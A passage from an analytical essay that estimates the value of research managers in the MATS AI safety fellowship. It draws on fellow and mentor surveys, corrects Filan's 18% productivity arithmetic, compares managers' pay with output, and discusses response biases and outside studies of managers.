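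Extension fellows who had rarely worked with a manager weren't sure what to use one for, and others wanted managers to be more proactive so that nobody would "fall through the cracks". In one case, nobody introduced new fellows at the start to the earlier fellow whose research they were extending. MATS thinks an early conversation could have saved several weeks. Three weeks would be 120 hours, or twelve times the gain that the median winter fellow reported for a whole programme. If benefits are that uneven, a manager can seem almost useless for two months and then be very valuable by sending one email.

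The extension phase has since lengthened to 6 or 12 months, according to *What I like about MATS and research management*, a manager's account. Mentors now usually meet fellows for only half an hour a week, so fellows today may depend more on their research managers than those surveyed did.

There is less published evidence for 2025 and 2026. An unsigned analysis by MATS (2026) reports a survey of 123 former fellows from the third quarter of 2025, which asked how MATS had made a difference to them.

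| Reason for the difference MATS made | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| Stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

When asked about their careers, about one former fellow in ten named one-to-one support, a category that includes research management and probably support from other staff. The answers can't show how much more anyone got done during the programme. The analysis is also careless in places. According to its conclusions, former fellows named skills less often than connections and credentials, but skills rank first in its table. It does include a warning that engaged and successful people were more likely to respond.

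### Filan's 18%

In the MATS recruitment post, Daniel Filan writes that fellows on average estimate getting 18% more done because of research management. He doesn't name the survey, but the figure probably comes from a later cohort than winter 2023-24, when the average was 14%. MATS doesn't appear to have published the question or the number of respondents. Shorter mentor meetings, better managers or a few enthusiastic answers could explain the increase.

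Filan then reasons that a manager with six fellows adds about as much research as an average fellow, if the numbers can be taken at face value, which he considers plausible but not obvious. On those numbers, the manager adds slightly less, about 0.92 of an average fellow. A fellow who would produce 1 unit of research alone produces 1.18 with a manager, so six fellows gain 1.08 units in total. The average MATS fellow also has a manager and produces 1.18 units, and 1.08 / 1.18 is 0.92. A manager needs between six and seven fellows to add as much as one average fellow.

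A bigger problem is that some research is worth far more than the rest. Take five ordinary fellows whose work is worth 1 unit each without a manager, and a sixth whose work is worth 10, so that the average is 2.5. The 18% could come about in different ways:

| Gain for each ordinary fellow | Gain for the exceptional fellow | Average gain | Value added | Value added, in average unmanaged fellows |
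|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 18% | 18% | 2.7 | 1.08 |
| 20% | 8% | 18% | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 58% | 18% | 6.3 | 2.52 |

Nobody has published evidence on how the gains relate to the quality of the research. The experienced winter fellow saw little use in the meetings, which might suggest that the strongest researchers gain least, but one person's view is weak evidence.

Filan's comparison also leaves out mentors, who are scarce. A research manager who adds 0.9 of a fellow without using any more mentoring may be worth more than an extra fellow, who would need a mentor.

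### Comparing the gain with a manager's pay

CBAI's advertised maximum of $145,000 a year comes to about $27,900 for ten weeks. The table shows that amount divided by the output a manager adds with six fellows, using the correction above.

| Estimate of the gain per fellow | Output added, in average fellows | Manager's pay per fellow's worth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 18%, quoted by Filan | 0.92 | $30,000 |
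| 14%, winter average | 0.74 | $38,000 |
| 10%, winter median | 0.55 | $51,000 |
| 21 of 400 hours, winter average | 0.30 | $93,000 |
| 10 of 400 hours, winter median | 0.15 | $191,000 |

A fellow costs $12,000 in stipend at the winter rate and about $10,000 in compute at the early 2026 rate. Mentors who reported extra productive hours valued them at an average of $690 each, though very few people answered. At that rate, 20 hours of a mentor's time with one fellow would cost $13,800, bringing the total to about $36,000 before housing and an office.

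Going by the percentages, a research manager with six fellows costs roughly as much as the extra fellow they stand in for, but going by the hours, the manager costs several times as much. If the manager had twelve fellows and each still gained as much, every figure in the last column would halve, but we can't tell from the surveys whether fellows would gain as much from a busier manager.

The grant valuations allow a different comparison. Fellows and mentors together valued research management at $183,810 in winter 2023-24.

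| Cost counted, for 63 fellows over ten weeks | Cost | Valuation divided by cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only 90 minutes a week per fellow | $66,000 | 2.8 |
| Full pay, 12 fellows per manager | $146,000 | 1.3 |
| Full pay, 6 fellows per manager | $293,000 | 0.6 |

The cost of the one-on-ones lies between the manager's full salary, which also covers running events, helping to select mentors and looking after logistics, and pay for the 90 minutes alone, since a programme can't hire someone for just that time. The salaries also exclude benefits and payroll taxes, while the valuations exclude whatever the wider field gains from better research. The expense looks justified for a programme that already gives its managers plenty of other useful work. For one that would hire a full-time manager solely to support six fellows, it depends on whether the percentages are believable.

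### What respondents credited

Many of the winter comments describe better decisions, which helps explain why people might report a large gain in accomplishments and a small one in hours. One fellow said their manager was excellent for keeping them on track, setting goals and changing plans when needed, and wished they'd had a research manager during their PhD. Another liked going over what the team had achieved each week and what came next. That fellow's manager had also encouraged them to think about the reasons for their research direction, and had commented on grant applications and presentations.

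One manager told a fellow how earlier fellows had experienced MATS, which helped the fellow spend the ten weeks more deliberately. Other fellows mentioned emotional support. One said their manager had supported the whole team, especially a member who was struggling, and another thought talking with their manager had prevented worse burnout. A burnt-out researcher loses weeks, so this support could be worth far more than ten hours to a few people and nothing to the rest.

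Mentors mostly noticed that meetings went better. One said that fellows sometimes arrived with a sensible plan for the rest of the programme and were very aware of the deadlines. Another used the manager's notes to judge how a fellow felt about the project, and guessed that they would have settled on the same direction anyway, but more slowly. A third said the manager gave the fellows' projects a structure that the mentor didn't have the time, or quite the ability, to provide.

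Extension fellows named similar benefits in the MATS retrospective, especially accountability, project management, emotional support and better interactions with mentors. They also valued help with priorities and technical ideas. These answers don't show which practices help most, because fellows who got all of this help from one manager can't easily tell which part made the difference.

### Why the estimates could be wrong

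Every figure from these surveys depends on people imagining how the programme would have gone without a research manager. Nearly half of the winter fellows were students, and many had little idea how fast they would have worked alone. But the fellow who reported a gain of more than 100% had several earlier research projects to compare with.

Gratitude probably pushes the answers up. Fellows saw their manager every week, and it feels unkind to write 0% about someone who helped you. MATS could also tell who had written some of the answers, since it followed up with the fellow who valued coaching at $40,000. Most winter fellows applied for the extension phase, so they may have wanted to please MATS. The hours question is about how many *more* productive hours people had, so fellows who felt the meetings wasted their time had little encouragement to say so.

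MATS was also judging its own service, and its retrospectives matter to funders. One reader of the summer report on MATS asked for the programme's total cost to assess its cost-effectiveness. MATS did publish unflattering results, such as the mentors' net promoter score of +7 and critical comments from fellows. This makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, but everyone at MATS could still share an unintentional bias.

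Some errors make fellows' answers understate how much research managers helped. A month after the invented meeting, Mara would probably remember the quick checks as entirely her own ideas and give Tom's question no credit. Fellows also answered too early to know about slower benefits, such as a better choice of job.

The mentors' figures are the weakest, because with only 15 answers one person can change the results substantially. If one mentor had claimed 50 of the 130 hours, the others would average under 6 hours instead of 8.9.

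A control group would help, but a small one wouldn't settle the question. Suppose MATS could score each fellow's output, and the scores had a standard deviation of half the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 14% gain at the usual significance level, it would need about 200 fellows with a manager and 200 without. According to MATS, the summer 2026 programme made about 120 offers, so the experiment would take more than three cohorts of that size. With 30 fellows in each group, it could reliably detect only gains of about 36% or more. Few programmes would withhold support from 200 people, but they could give some fellows a manager from the first week and others from the fifth.

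### Studies from outside AI safety

Researchers elsewhere have found stronger ways to measure managers. *Do Managers Matter* (Choudhury, Khanna and Makridis, 2020) studied scientists whose managers changed and found, among other results, that their overall mood and sentiment rose by 8.5% after the first change of manager. Fellows in the MATS surveys who feel better about their work may report having done more of it. Better mood may also lead to better work, and a survey of feelings and estimates can't separate the two effects.

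*How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) has the best design for isolating a manager's own contribution. In a laboratory, it randomly assigned each manager to several teams in turn and accounted for every individual's skill. If the members' own skills predict a score of 100 for each of four teams, and the teams score 108, 111, 109 and 112 under one manager, the extra 10 points or so probably come from the manager. A single high score could come from luck or unusual chemistry. Random assignment also avoids a constant problem in comparing real teams, where good managers may have attracted good people.

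Weidmann and colleagues found that managers greatly affected team performance. An earlier version of the paper, *How Do You Find a Good Manager* (2024), estimates that a good manager affects team performance roughly twice as much as a good worker does. People who did well as managers in the laboratory were also substantially more likely to be promoted in their real jobs, so the experiment apparently measured something lasting.

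The experiment compared better managers with worse ones, so it can't confirm that fellows with a manager get 14% or 18% more done than fellows without one. Its managers also ran teams on a shared task, whereas a fellowship research manager advises individuals and often can't tell them what to do. The experiment does give a reason to distrust any single average. If managers differ as much as it suggests, the 14% could be an average of managers who add 25% and managers who add almost nothing, and a programme would gain more from identifying the better managers than from estimating the average more precisely.

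In the experiment, people who wanted to be in charge did worse than people assigned by lottery. The 2024 version attributes this partly to overconfidence, especially about their own social skills. This makes hiring research managers harder, because everyone who applies has volunteered and most will say they are good with people. Skill at making economic decisions predicted success much better than age, gender or ethnicity did. An employer could test a similar skill by describing three fellows' problems to applicants and asking how they would divide five free hours among them.
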